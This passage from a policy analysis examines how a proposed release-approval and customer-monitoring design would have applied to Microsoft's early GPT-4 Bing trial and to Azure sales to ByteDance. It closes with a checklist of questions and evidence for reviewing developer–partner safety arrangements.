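Microsoft's trial would have needed approval because members of the public were using GPT-4 without knowing it. The approval rule alone might have made no difference, since Microsoft reportedly went ahead despite OpenAI's advice. The separate key would have stopped the trial before it began. But in 2022, hardware that could enforce such a key on AI chips was only just becoming available, so Microsoft might well have had a readable copy of the model anyway.

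In that case, the weekly list would have shown the trial within about seven days, and OpenAI's head of safety could have suspended it that afternoon, without waiting for reports that Bing was acting strangely. The secretary would also have notified the directors in writing. They had reason to want a notice that didn't pass through the chief executive. Fortune (2024) quotes Helen Toner as saying that Altman gave the directors "inaccurate information about the formal safety processes" on several occasions.

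The chatbot might still have reached the public under this design. Rosie Campbell testified that the model was not a huge risk, and that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" (*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). Reviewers who agreed with her might have approved a small trial in India if Microsoft told the users. They might also have approved Bing's launch the following February, as the companies' own reviewers apparently did. But they would have had the complaints from India, and could have asked for the limit on long conversations before the launch.

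#### The ByteDance sales

ByteDance trains its own models and spends far more than $10 million a year, so it would have triggered a review. The design would have made a difference at the next step, when the board could have required closer monitoring. Ford and Hawkins report that Microsoft does not apply such monitoring to its customers in China.

The board could also have sent an investigator into Azure's records, which would have helped OpenAI more than complaining to Microsoft. Access to such records matters in cases besides ByteDance's. *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* mentions an October report that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained new models on GPT-6 Astra's answers. If that is true, OpenAI needs to know whether the answers came through its own service or a partner's.

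The sales would have continued, because the board can't veto a lawful customer. The board would also have missed any distillation that ByteDance did later on its own computers, unless the pattern of requests revealed it. It could not have satisfied the Select Committee on the CCP, whose chairman objects to American companies helping China catch up in AI at all. That objection is about national policy, so two companies shouldn't settle it in a private meeting when Congress can pass an export law.

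Microsoft would also have had to accept the customer rule. OpenAI had little bargaining power when it first licensed its models, but more in October 2025 and April 2026, when the companies rewrote their terms. Developers should ask for the rule when they negotiate a first licence, before the partner has a billion-dollar customer to protect.

### A checklist for an existing arrangement

A contract clause shows what the companies intended. Wherever possible, the right-hand column also includes evidence of whether they did it. Outsiders will rarely get all of this evidence, but large customers, investors, auditors and regulators can ask for it.

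| Question | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Can someone stop the partner from releasing a model? | The clause, and a record of a release that reviewers delayed or refused |
| Do small public trials count as releases? | A definition that covers any outside user who has not agreed to be a tester |
| Does the developer's refusal bind the partner? | Wording that covers unreleased models and copies the partner already has |
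| Whose rules bind customers on the cloud route? | The customer terms for that model, and the developer's right to enforce them |
| How does the partner supervise customers that train rival models? | A written monitoring policy, and an investigator with access to the records |
| Does every route meet the same minimum? | A list of safeguards for each route, and results from the same tests on all of them |
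| Who can exempt a customer from monitoring? | A list of exemptions that shows the developer's consent to each |
| Who could copy the weights? | An independent security report that covers the partner's staff as well as intruders |
| How quickly can the companies withdraw a model? | The time their last drill took, across all regions and endpoints |
| Does the partner report incidents to the developer? | A deadline in hours, and a log of past warnings with their dates |
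| Do directors hear about breaches? | Notices sent directly to a named committee at each company |
| Does anyone independent check both companies? | A recent audit that compares approvals with the partner's server records |
| Can the public see the safety terms? | A dated text that names both companies and any agreement it replaces |
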